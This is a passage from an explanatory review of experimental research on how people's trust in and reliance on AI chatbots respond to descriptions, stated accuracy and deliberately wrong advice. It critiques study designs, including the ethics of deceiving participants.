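Finally, the sample has to be large enough to rule out effects that matter. In an equivalence test, researchers set limits around zero and test whether the true effect lies between them. Liu and colleagues set the limits at 0.28 standard deviations in either direction, the smallest effect their study was designed to detect. The test indicated that the effect on attitude change was within these limits (p = .037). But 0.28 standard deviations is roughly five points on the agreement scale, or half the average shift, so an effect of two or three points is still possible.

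Liu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. The results were 12 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. This ratio depends on the size of effect that the second hypothesis predicts. Their approximation allows for very large effects, and a hypothesis of only a small effect would have predicted the results better.

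The study found neither a reliable difference nor equivalence in the number of counter-arguments people made, so whether there is an effect on this outcome is still unknown.

Even a convincing null result applies only to the label and topic in the study. Liu and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which chatbots were less persuasive when people believed the chatbots had a partisan bias. A Chinese label might also matter more in a debate about Taiwan.

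### Motives and metaphors

Earlier experiments found larger effects of descriptions on users' opinions. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, introduced a mental health chatbot as caring, manipulative or without motives. Of the 310 participants, 160 talked to GPT-3 and 150 to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. They then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

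| Chatbot | Told no motives | Told manipulative | Told caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| ELIZA | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

The description made a significant difference only for GPT-3. ELIZA's scores were already so low that describing it as manipulative could hardly reduce them, though describing it as caring could have raised them.

People don't always believe what researchers tell them about a chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. For GPT-3, the study's supplement shows a trust gap between "caring" and "manipulative" of 1.3 points when participants are grouped by what they were told, and 2.8 points when they are grouped by what they believed. Only the smaller gap is an effect of the description, because participants reported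 their beliefs after the conversation, and a bad conversation may have led some of them to decide that the chatbot was manipulative.

Praising a chatbot's competence can backfire. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), participants planned a trip with a travel chatbot. Some read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others that it was modelled on a "shrewd travel executive" or a trained professional. Trained customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing which description the participant had read.

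| Rating out of 5 | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to use it again | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues think people judged the chatbot by the difference between what they expected and what they got. Participants may also have used the scale differently, rating the bot by the standard of a toddler. If so, both groups could have had the same opinion of its abilities. Asking participants how many of its answers were right would help separate these explanations.

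In a separate survey, people who only read the descriptions were more interested in trying the bots with high-competence descriptions (2.95 out of 5, compared with 1.50). A study that measured opinions only before use would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured them only afterwards.

### Sham AI

Researchers can also measure the effect of expectations by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who thought an AI was adapting word puzzles to them rated their own performance higher. Their error rates didn't change significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that AI placebos don't affect objective performance, though a non-significant result alone can't establish that.

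*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) found a small effect on performance. Its 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half the trials, they were told that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels. They were right 90.1% of the time with the sham AI and 89.4% without it, and responded 7 milliseconds faster with it. However, only 27 participants fully believed in the AI, and the gain in speed was no smaller among the doubters, which would be unexpected if belief caused it.

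Kloft and colleagues told about half the participants that the AI improved performance and the rest that it worsened performance. Both groups expected to do better with it. The researchers conclude that people's high expectations of AI persist despite negative descriptions, but a follow-up with 90 people suggests that some participants hadn't absorbed the description. All 90 read the negative version, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half did not expect to get more letters right with the AI, while the others did. Both groups expected to be faster with it.

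A sham can also serve as a control when researchers test a real AI, as a placebo does in a drug trial. Researchers can estimate the effect of expectations by comparing the sham with no AI, and what the system adds by comparing the real AI with the sham. Users would soon notice a chatbot that did nothing, but researchers can fake a single feature. For example, they could tell all participants that a chatbot adapts to their medical history, but switch this feature off for half of them.

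### Stated and observed accuracy

None of these descriptions included an accuracy figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. Before starting, each participant read either that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, or no figure at all.

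All these claims were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models that had those accuracies on earlier data and made the same predictions for the 40 cases.

Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Before this screen, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, compared with 1.4% afterwards. Seeing the model's results reduced the influence of the stated accuracy but didn't remove it.

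People agreed with the model more often after seeing their own score and the model's, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. They were probably comparing it with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had done at least as well as the model. People who saw only the model's score might have reacted differently.

In another experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied both the model's stated accuracy (50% or 90%) and its observed accuracy (55%, 80% or 100%). Observed accuracy differed only in the first 20 cases. Everyone saw the same predictions in the last 20, so differences in reliance there came from what people had learned earlier. People switched to the model's answer more often if it had done better in the first 20 cases, whichever accuracy claim they had read, though the claim still had an effect.

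But participants never learned whether the model was right in any particular case. Like the stated accuracy, the "observed" accuracy was just a figure on a screen, though it described the cases they had just seen. Chatbot users rarely get such a score. The man on warfarin may never find out how many of his chatbot's answers were right, so a false claim about the chatbot could influence him for much longer.

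Even a poor accuracy figure can increase trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, people trusted a model more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. Studies of stated accuracy therefore need a group that gets no figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance.

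### The two-by-two design

To compare the effects of a chatbot's actual competence and its reputation, researchers can vary both at once. Suppose they build two chatbots that answer questions about drug interactions, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%. They tell half of each chatbot's users that it is 60% accurate and the other half that it is 90% accurate. The table shows invented figures for the share of answers that users follow:

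| Actual accuracy | Told 60% | Told 90% | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| 90% | 64% | 84% | 20 points |
| **Effect of actual accuracy** | 14 points | 30 points | |

Three calculations summarise the results:

- **Average effect of stated accuracy:** (4 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12 points.
- **Average effect of actual accuracy:** (14 + 30) ÷ 2 = 22 points.
- **Interaction:** 20 − 4 = 16 points. The claim adds 16 points more to reliance on the good chatbot than on the bad one.

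In this example, users largely ignore a false boast, presumably because they notice the chatbot's errors, so the average effect of 12 points describes neither chatbot well. An interaction is also harder to detect than an average effect of the same size. It is a difference between two differences, so its margin of error is twice as large, and detecting it takes about four times as many participants.

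Actual accuracy can affect reliance even if users don't think more highly of the better chatbot. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and users accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from either. They will follow 75% of the better chatbot's answers (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%) and 60% of the other's (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). Reliance differs by 15 points only because the better chatbot gives more right answers. Researchers can check for this by reporting reliance on right and wrong answers separately, or by giving everyone the same answers in the last part of the study, as Yin and colleagues did.

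This design raises ethical problems because two of the four groups hear a false claim and half the participants use a chatbot that is often wrong. Researchers should at least use invented patients and tell participants the truth afterwards.

### When expectations change the conversation

A description can also change what users write, and therefore what the chatbot answers. The man with the sore back may list all his medicines if he thinks he is using a specialist medical chatbot, but just ask what helps with back pain if he thinks it is a general assistant. The same model might then advise against ibuprofen in the first conversation and recommend it in the second. The description would have changed the chatbot's accuracy as well as his opinion of it.

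Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of such a feedback loop with GPT-3. When users thought the chatbot was manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative as the conversation went on. The evidence for a positive loop is weaker. When users thought the chatbot was caring, one of two sentiment-analysis programs detected a significant increase in how positive its messages were, but neither detected one in the users' messages. Conversations with ELIZA showed neither pattern. These comparisons again use beliefs that people reported afterwards, so a conversation that became negative may have led users to think the chatbot was manipulative.

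Khadpe and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the workers who played the chatbot to keep their replies neutral and giving them templates for common exchanges. Even so, people who expected a warm chatbot wrote more and talked to it for about four minutes longer. The kinds of words people used didn't differ significantly between groups, but without an equivalence test this is weak evidence that the conversations were the same.

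Fixed transcripts solve the problem completely. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied how 500 people reacted to information about the risks of using language models for health questions. Everyone saw the same five conversations. Participants clicked "Send" to submit a question the researchers had written, then watched a prepared answer appear as if the chatbot were typing it. But they couldn't ask about their own health or follow up on a doubtful answer, so the study can't show whether the risk information would have made them ask better questions.

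Researchers could combine both methods by letting some participants talk to a chatbot freely and showing the transcripts to others under different descriptions. They could use the transcripts to measure how a description affects people's judgement of the same answers, and the live conversations to measure its total effect, including any change in the answers.

### When participants guess what researchers want

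Participants may guess what a study is about and try to give the researchers the result they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. This is a particular risk when only the chatbot's description varies, because someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulative can easily guess why the next question is about trust.

Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by presenting their experiment as a study of general attitudes to AI and health. Participants who read the risk information reported 0.45 standard deviations less trust than those who saw only a standard disclaimer. But the participants who read about the risks had also rated the importance of each one and written about what they had read, so many could probably still guess the aim.

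Demand effects are likely to be stronger for ratings than for behaviour, since ticking a lower number takes little effort. They could help explain why the Chinese label lowered trust ratings in Liu and colleagues' study but didn't change how people argued. Some participants may also have distrusted the Chinese chatbot more than they admitted because they didn't want to seem prejudiced.

Showing each participant only one description makes the study's aim harder to guess, and paying for correct answers gives participants a reason not to answer just to please the researchers. In Yin and colleagues' main experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct prediction, and stated accuracy affected them about as much as it affected those paid a flat fee. This is some evidence against a demand effect, although 10 cents may have been too little to change anyone's behaviour.

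Researchers can also ask participants what they thought the study was about, but the wording and timing matter. Khadpe and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone had realised that the chatbot was human, so they asked at the end how people thought the system worked. Asking directly whether it was human would have suggested the idea to participants. In the first experiment, 13 participants suspected it was human, often because of a typo or a slow reply.

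To estimate how large a demand effect could be, researchers can create one. They tell one randomly assigned group that the study is expected to show people trusting the chatbot more, and another that it is expected to show people trusting it less. If these statements hardly change how often participants follow the chatbot's advice, participants' guesses about the study's aim are unlikely to explain a large effect of the description.

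## Giving users wrong answers without telling them

Researchers can also keep a chatbot's description the same and secretly change its accuracy, as Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust requires. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, across three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Suppose a mug and a saucer cost £11 together, and the mug costs £10 more than the saucer. The saucer costs 50p, but many people think it costs £1, which would make the mug £11 and the pair £12.

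In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory, where 121 worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and could type whatever answer they liked.

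| Condition | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by just over 14 when it was wrong (15 in Shaw and Nave's abstract). These averages cover all the puzzles, but people opened the chat for only about 54% of them, so the advice must have had a larger effect on those who read it. If the advice made no difference when the chat stayed closed, the overall gap of 39.5 points between right and wrong advice becomes 39.5 ÷ 0.536, or about 74 points, on the puzzles where people opened the chat.

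People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without. A small rise was justified, because even the rigged chatbot raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

### How many people the chatbot misled

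When participants in Shaw and Nave's study opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure may overstate how often the chatbot misled them, because Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that many people give unaided and didn't record participants' answers before they opened the chat.

The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat for only 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they looked. Of every 80 answers that matched the chatbot's mistake, about 27 replaced a right answer and the other 53 would probably have been wrong without the advice.

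A researcher could avoid this problem by having the chatbot give a wrong answer that few people would reach alone, such as £3 for the saucer. Participants who answered £3 would almost certainly have got it from the chatbot, though this mistake might also be easier for participants to spot.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people worked on six puzzles with the chatbot and one without it. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% with the chatbot and from 46.9% to 32.6% without it.

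Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot can protect people against time pressure, but their pooled data from all three experiments suggest no protection on average. The time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both with right advice and with no chatbot. Among participants who opened the chat at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the advice was right, compared with 17.5 points among those who rarely or never opened it. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Shaw and Nave also counted timeouts as wrong answers, so a participant who read the right answer but typed it too late was marked wrong.

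In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed right advice slightly more often.

| Share of puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
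| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped people spot wrong advice, but they also helped people working without a chatbot. Compared with having no chatbot, using one that gave wrong answers lowered scores by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no clear evidence that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

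Shaw and Nave always combined the payment with the feedback, so they can't say which one mattered. Payment gives people a reason to check an answer, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. A two-by-two design would separate their effects.

### Who followed the wrong answers

In the first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow them. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard also solved more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong.

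Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, using three statements from Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, so relying on the chatbot could have raised their trust. Measuring trust a few days before the puzzles would largely solve this.

The puzzles make the other results hard to interpret because, according to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), several studies argue that scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test mostly reflect numerical and other cognitive ability. The people who resisted wrong advice may have been better at arithmetic without being more reflective.

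### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for accepting an AI's answer without evaluating it, so that the answer replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision without realising they have handed the decision over.

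The experiments didn't observe any of this reasoning. Shaw and Nave looked at cases in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They called it surrender if the person gave the chatbot's answer (73.2% of cases) and offloading if the person rejected that answer and solved the puzzle (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

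Participants count as having surrendered under this measure even if they worked through the mug puzzle, arrived at £1 and then saw the chatbot agree. The measure leaves out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation. Researchers could study scrutiny more directly by recording how long people spend on the explanation or asking them to think aloud. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a mathematical model of advice-taking, suggests measuring how advice changes people's search for further information, but it also shows that advice can give a rational person good reason to search less.

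### Why following a wrong answer can be sensible

It makes sense to follow an adviser who seems more likely to be right than you are, even though they will sometimes be wrong. If a good pharmacist makes a rare mistake about ibuprofen, the patient was unlucky rather than careless to believe it.

Shaw and Nave's participants solved only 46% of the puzzles on their own, and they had good reason to expect more from GPT-4o. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of 150 similar puzzles and humans solved 38%. Even copying every answer from the rigged chatbot would have scored about 50%. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational.

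The objection becomes stronger if thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that following an AI can pay even for someone who would do better alone. In their model, a right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the problem oneself takes effort worth λ. A rational person then follows the AI if

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ ÷ (γ + β)

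Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and a participant would pay 2 cents to avoid working out the answer. The last term is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, so someone with a 60% chance of solving the problem alone should follow an AI that is at least 50% likely to be right. Higher stakes make this term smaller.

Holstein and colleagues then tried paying people to think for themselves. Their 180 participants received suggestions from an image classifier as they identified objects in distorted photos.

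| Bonus for solving a photo oneself | Accepted the AI's suggestion outright | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| For every photo | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

A bonus for every photo greatly reduced reliance but slightly lowered accuracy. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" photos just for the money, even when they agreed with the AI. Rewarding independence can therefore make people look less reliant without improving their judgment.

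The objection is weaker for the mug puzzle, because checking the answer takes only a few seconds. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI's answer together with all their other evidence, even in fields where AI has expertise. By that standard, someone who accepts £1 without adding up the prices has been careless, even if GPT-4o is usually right.

### Film questions and the option to say "I don't know"

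Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to answer the objection by using advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got the study's questions wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

Participants could also decline to answer, which Marcoccia and colleagues call suspending judgment. The man on warfarin suspends judgment if he decides he doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe and waits to ask a pharmacist. Researchers can't detect this if they require an answer to every question. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, it was the AI that could decline to advise.

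In experiment 1a, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so experiment 1b used stored replies. The figures in experiment 1b were 44% and 3%.

Two of the researchers classified the answers by hand, counting "I don't know", blank answers and random typing as suspension, but "green?" as an answer. Someone who left a box empty to get through a 30-pence survey faster therefore counted the same as someone who recognised that they didn't know. The AI gave hurried participants something easy to copy, which may explain part of the fall in suspension. An "I don't know" button and a rule against blank answers would help separate participants who were hurrying from those who recognised that they didn't know.

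Experiment 2 added a confidence rating after each question. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. The average without AI might be low partly because some people declined to answer and then rated their confidence at 0. But even if everyone who declined did this, average confidence in the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

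Asking people to rate their confidence may also have made them suspend judgment less often. Without AI, they did so on only 17% of questions in experiment 2, about half as often as in experiment 1. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, so they dropped it from experiment 3, and people without AI then suspended judgment on 32% of questions.

Participants with AI did about as well as if they had copied every reply. That would have got them 6–11% right, because one of the 18 stored replies clearly matches the answer key and another arguably does. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. But many of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the key accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle, "green" for a turtle and "a cat" for a pet.

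### Ten-cent stakes

In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. To make money on average, they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. The general rule is to answer if

chance of being right > β ÷ (γ + β)

If acting on a wrong answer about ibuprofen would harm a man on warfarin 19 times as much as acting on a right answer would help him, he should act on an answer only when he is more than 95% sure it is right.

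| Experiment and stakes | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, none | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, none | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, none | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The stakes did not significantly affect how often participants suspended judgment in experiment 2, where they read about the stakes only once. In experiment 3, a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, and people suspended judgment more often both with and without AI, but people with AI still answered far too often. At these rates, the average participant in experiment 3 would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

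Participants also asked for advice less often when money was at stake. The average number of requests across the six questions fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in experiment 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in experiment 3.

### Whether the objection survives

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspension can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool wasn't reliable. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could know at the time. Nobody told participants how accurate the AI was, and they never found out which answers were right.

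They also had reason to expect good answers, because stronger models can answer most of these questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested three such models in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right by the study's answer key. Participants working without AI or stakes were right on only 33–41% of the questions they attempted, so the AI didn't have to seem very good to be worth following.

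The same belief may explain why people suspended judgment less often. Someone who is 76% confident should answer, even if a mistake costs 10 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the level of certainty people require before they answer, but people may have kept the same standard and felt surer. To find out, researchers could ask participants how likely an answer is to be right before they decide whether to submit it. If people who are 40% sure submit their answers more often with AI than without it, their standard has changed.

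The fall in requests is harder to reconcile with the objection. Asking the AI was free, so people who thought it knew more than they did should have asked at least as often when money was at stake. Some participants probably had doubts about the AI that they acted on only when mistakes could cost them money. This fits Holstein and colleagues' model, in which people have little reason to make an effort when nothing is at stake, better than the idea that people simply believed the AI was competent. However, some may have used a search engine or another chatbot instead, which Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record.

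The objection therefore still holds, though it now depends more on participants' effort than on their beliefs. In a stricter test, researchers would truthfully tell participants that the AI gets about one in ten of these questions right. Participants who still copied its answers couldn't say they had expected it to be more accurate.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to this, because participants who got feedback could see the chatbot's mistakes. They still followed wrong advice 58% of the time. But the experiment had only seven puzzles, so they saw few mistakes, and those who opened the chat may have been unlikely to solve the puzzle alone.

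### Optional and unsolicited advice

When advice is optional, comparing people with and without access to a chatbot measures the effect of making it available, which depends partly on when people choose to use it. A school deciding whether to allow chatbots needs to know this effect. But researchers can't measure the effect of reading the advice by comparing people who asked for it with people who didn't, because the two groups differ in other ways. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, for instance, frequent users reported more trust in AI.

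*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to compare people who choose to use AI with people who decline. Participants planned events such as a camping trip. In one study, 200 people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's suggestions, and those who declined became more confident in themselves. In a second study, the researchers randomly decided which of 300 people would get the suggestions, and getting them raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. The first result therefore doesn't establish that working without AI builds self-confidence.

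Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment 4 displayed the advice automatically, as search engines do with AI summaries. This design shows how the advice affects everyone who sees it, including people who would never have asked for it, but it can't show who would seek advice or when.

The results were close to those of experiment 3. People had asked for advice on 88% of questions when it was optional and nothing was at stake, so displaying it automatically changed little. The two experiments also used separate samples. To measure the effect of making advice optional, researchers would need to randomly assign people from one sample to no advice, optional advice or automatic advice.

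Researchers can also vary how much effort it takes to get advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), AI recommendations appear automatically in some rounds, while in others participants must type a four- or six-character code to see one. If requests fell sharply when the code was two characters longer, convenience would explain people's use of AI better than a strong belief in its competence.

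### A preregistered prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that stakes would make people suspend judgment more often, but that this effect would be smaller with AI. The difference between the two effects was −3.4 points in experiment 2, −2.8 in experiment 3 and +1.2 in experiment 4. None of these differences was significant.

Because the prediction was on record, readers can see that it failed. Otherwise, the researchers could have claimed they had expected no interaction. Readers can also see that another result was exploratory. In experiments 3 and 4, stakes improved accuracy only for people with AI (p = .026 and .011 for the interaction). Experiment 2 had shown no such interaction (p = .576). The result is more believable because it appeared twice, but researchers should record it as a prediction and test it again.

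Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI and stakes acted largely independently, but the data don't establish this. The three estimates average about −2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to +2. Without AI, stakes raised suspension by only 4 to 9 points, so AI could have cancelled much of that effect without the experiments detecting it.

The answer also depends on whether one measures the effect in percentage points or as a ratio. In experiment 3, monetary stakes raised suspension from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The increase in percentage points was larger without AI, but suspension rose by a factor of about 1.3 without AI and more than 4 with it. As a ratio, the effect of stakes was therefore larger with AI, the opposite of the prediction. Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered an analysis in percentage points, so they couldn't choose the scale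 after seeing the results.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

Both research teams knowingly gave participants advice that was likely to be wrong, without warning them. Shaw and Nave instructed a chatbot to make mistakes, while Marcoccia and colleagues used mistakes a model had made on its own. A warning would have spoiled either study, so participants agreed to take part without this important information.

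Shaw and Nave had approval from the University of Pennsylvania's ethics board, obtained consent and debriefed participants. Marcoccia and colleagues don't mention consent or debriefing in their methods section, though they published their full instructions separately.

A false belief about a cartoon turtle does little harm, but participants playing for money lost some of it by following advice that the researchers knew was bad. Researchers can make up for the loss by paying everyone the full bonus at the end.

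Wrong medical advice is more dangerous than most other wrong answers, even if the patients are invented, because a participant may remember months later that a chatbot said ibuprofen was safe with warfarin. A debriefing should therefore give the right answer to every question instead of just saying that some of the advice was false. Online participants can close the page before the debriefing, so researchers also need a way to send them the corrections.

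A general warning that the AI can make mistakes lets people give better-informed consent without revealing which answers are wrong. Colombatto and colleagues gave participants such a warning and advised them to check important information. The researchers had removed a key step from each of ChatGPT's plans, and people who used ChatGPT's advice still tended to miss that step. A warning therefore doesn't necessarily ruin such a study, and researchers can measure its effect by giving it to a random half of participants.

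Researchers can avoid the deception by telling participants how often the chatbot is right. If they also measure how well each person does alone, they can calculate when that person would do better by following the chatbot, and so which participants follow it too often. But this wouldn't show how people behave in ordinary use, when they usually aren't told how accurate a chatbot is.

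## Tracking trust over repeated conversations

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they got feedback and earned money for right answers, so either the feedback or the money could explain the change. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback without paying anyone for accuracy. In four preregistered experiments, they tested whether people learn how reliable an adviser is over a series of short conversations.

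### Building a track record in four questions

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a jar of sourdough starter is half full if the starter doubles every day and fills the jar on day 10. (The answer is day 9, not day 5.) The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered each one again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer.

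The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of them. Jones and colleagues used questions each student had felt sure about, two of which the student had answered correctly and two incorrectly. Feedback is more striking when students are confident in their answers, because someone who was sure of a wrong answer and then learns that the adviser was right has a good reason to take the adviser seriously.

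This mix of questions also meant that every adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students couldn't judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them. An adviser that is always right disputes the student's two wrong answers, and one that is always wrong disputes the two right answers.

In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer, and the adviser was right for half the students. Experiments 1 and 2 used a question the student had been unsure about, because people change doubtful answers more easily and Jones and colleagues wanted any persuasion to be easy to observe. But if nearly everyone changes their answer, the adviser's record can have little effect on how many do.

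### How often people would switch anyway

People who are unsure of an answer may choose the other option when asked again, even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Here c is the person's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches, and someone with no confidence switches half the time. If c is 0.2, the probability of switching is (1 − 0.2) ÷ 2, or 40%. Average confidence in the test answers was 21%, so an adviser that persuaded 40% of students would have done no better than chance.

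The formula assumes that an unsure person guesses afresh each time. The baseline is too high if people tend to repeat their first guess, and too low for confident people if they sometimes reread a question and spot their own mistake.

A control group would replace these assumptions with a measurement. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), some people took a quiz alone and got 70.2% right. Others got 82.4% right when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group rated an opinion, chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic and rated the opinion again. The second design would suit Jones and colleagues better, because it measures how much answers change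 when nobody argues against them.

### With and without feedback

In Experiment 2, 128 students went through the same procedure but weren't told the correct answers between conversations. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded students in the test.

| Adviser's record | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
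| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who received feedback followed an adviser with a perfect record significantly more often than one that had always been wrong (p = .005). The test rules were the same for everyone, so the difference comes from what students had learned about the adviser. But even an adviser that had made four mistakes in a row persuaded 61% of students, well above the 40% baseline. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

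In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser persuaded only 35% of the students it disagreed with in the fourth conversation, but 61% in the test. Students had felt sure of their fourth answer and unsure of their fifth, so the rise doesn't mean that they had begun to trust the adviser again.

Most experiments on AI advice resemble Experiment 2. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies, of which only six told participants how their decisions turned out. The other studies are realistic in this respect, because ordinary chatbot users often don't find out either, but they can't show how well people learn when they do find out.

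### Separating track record from argument

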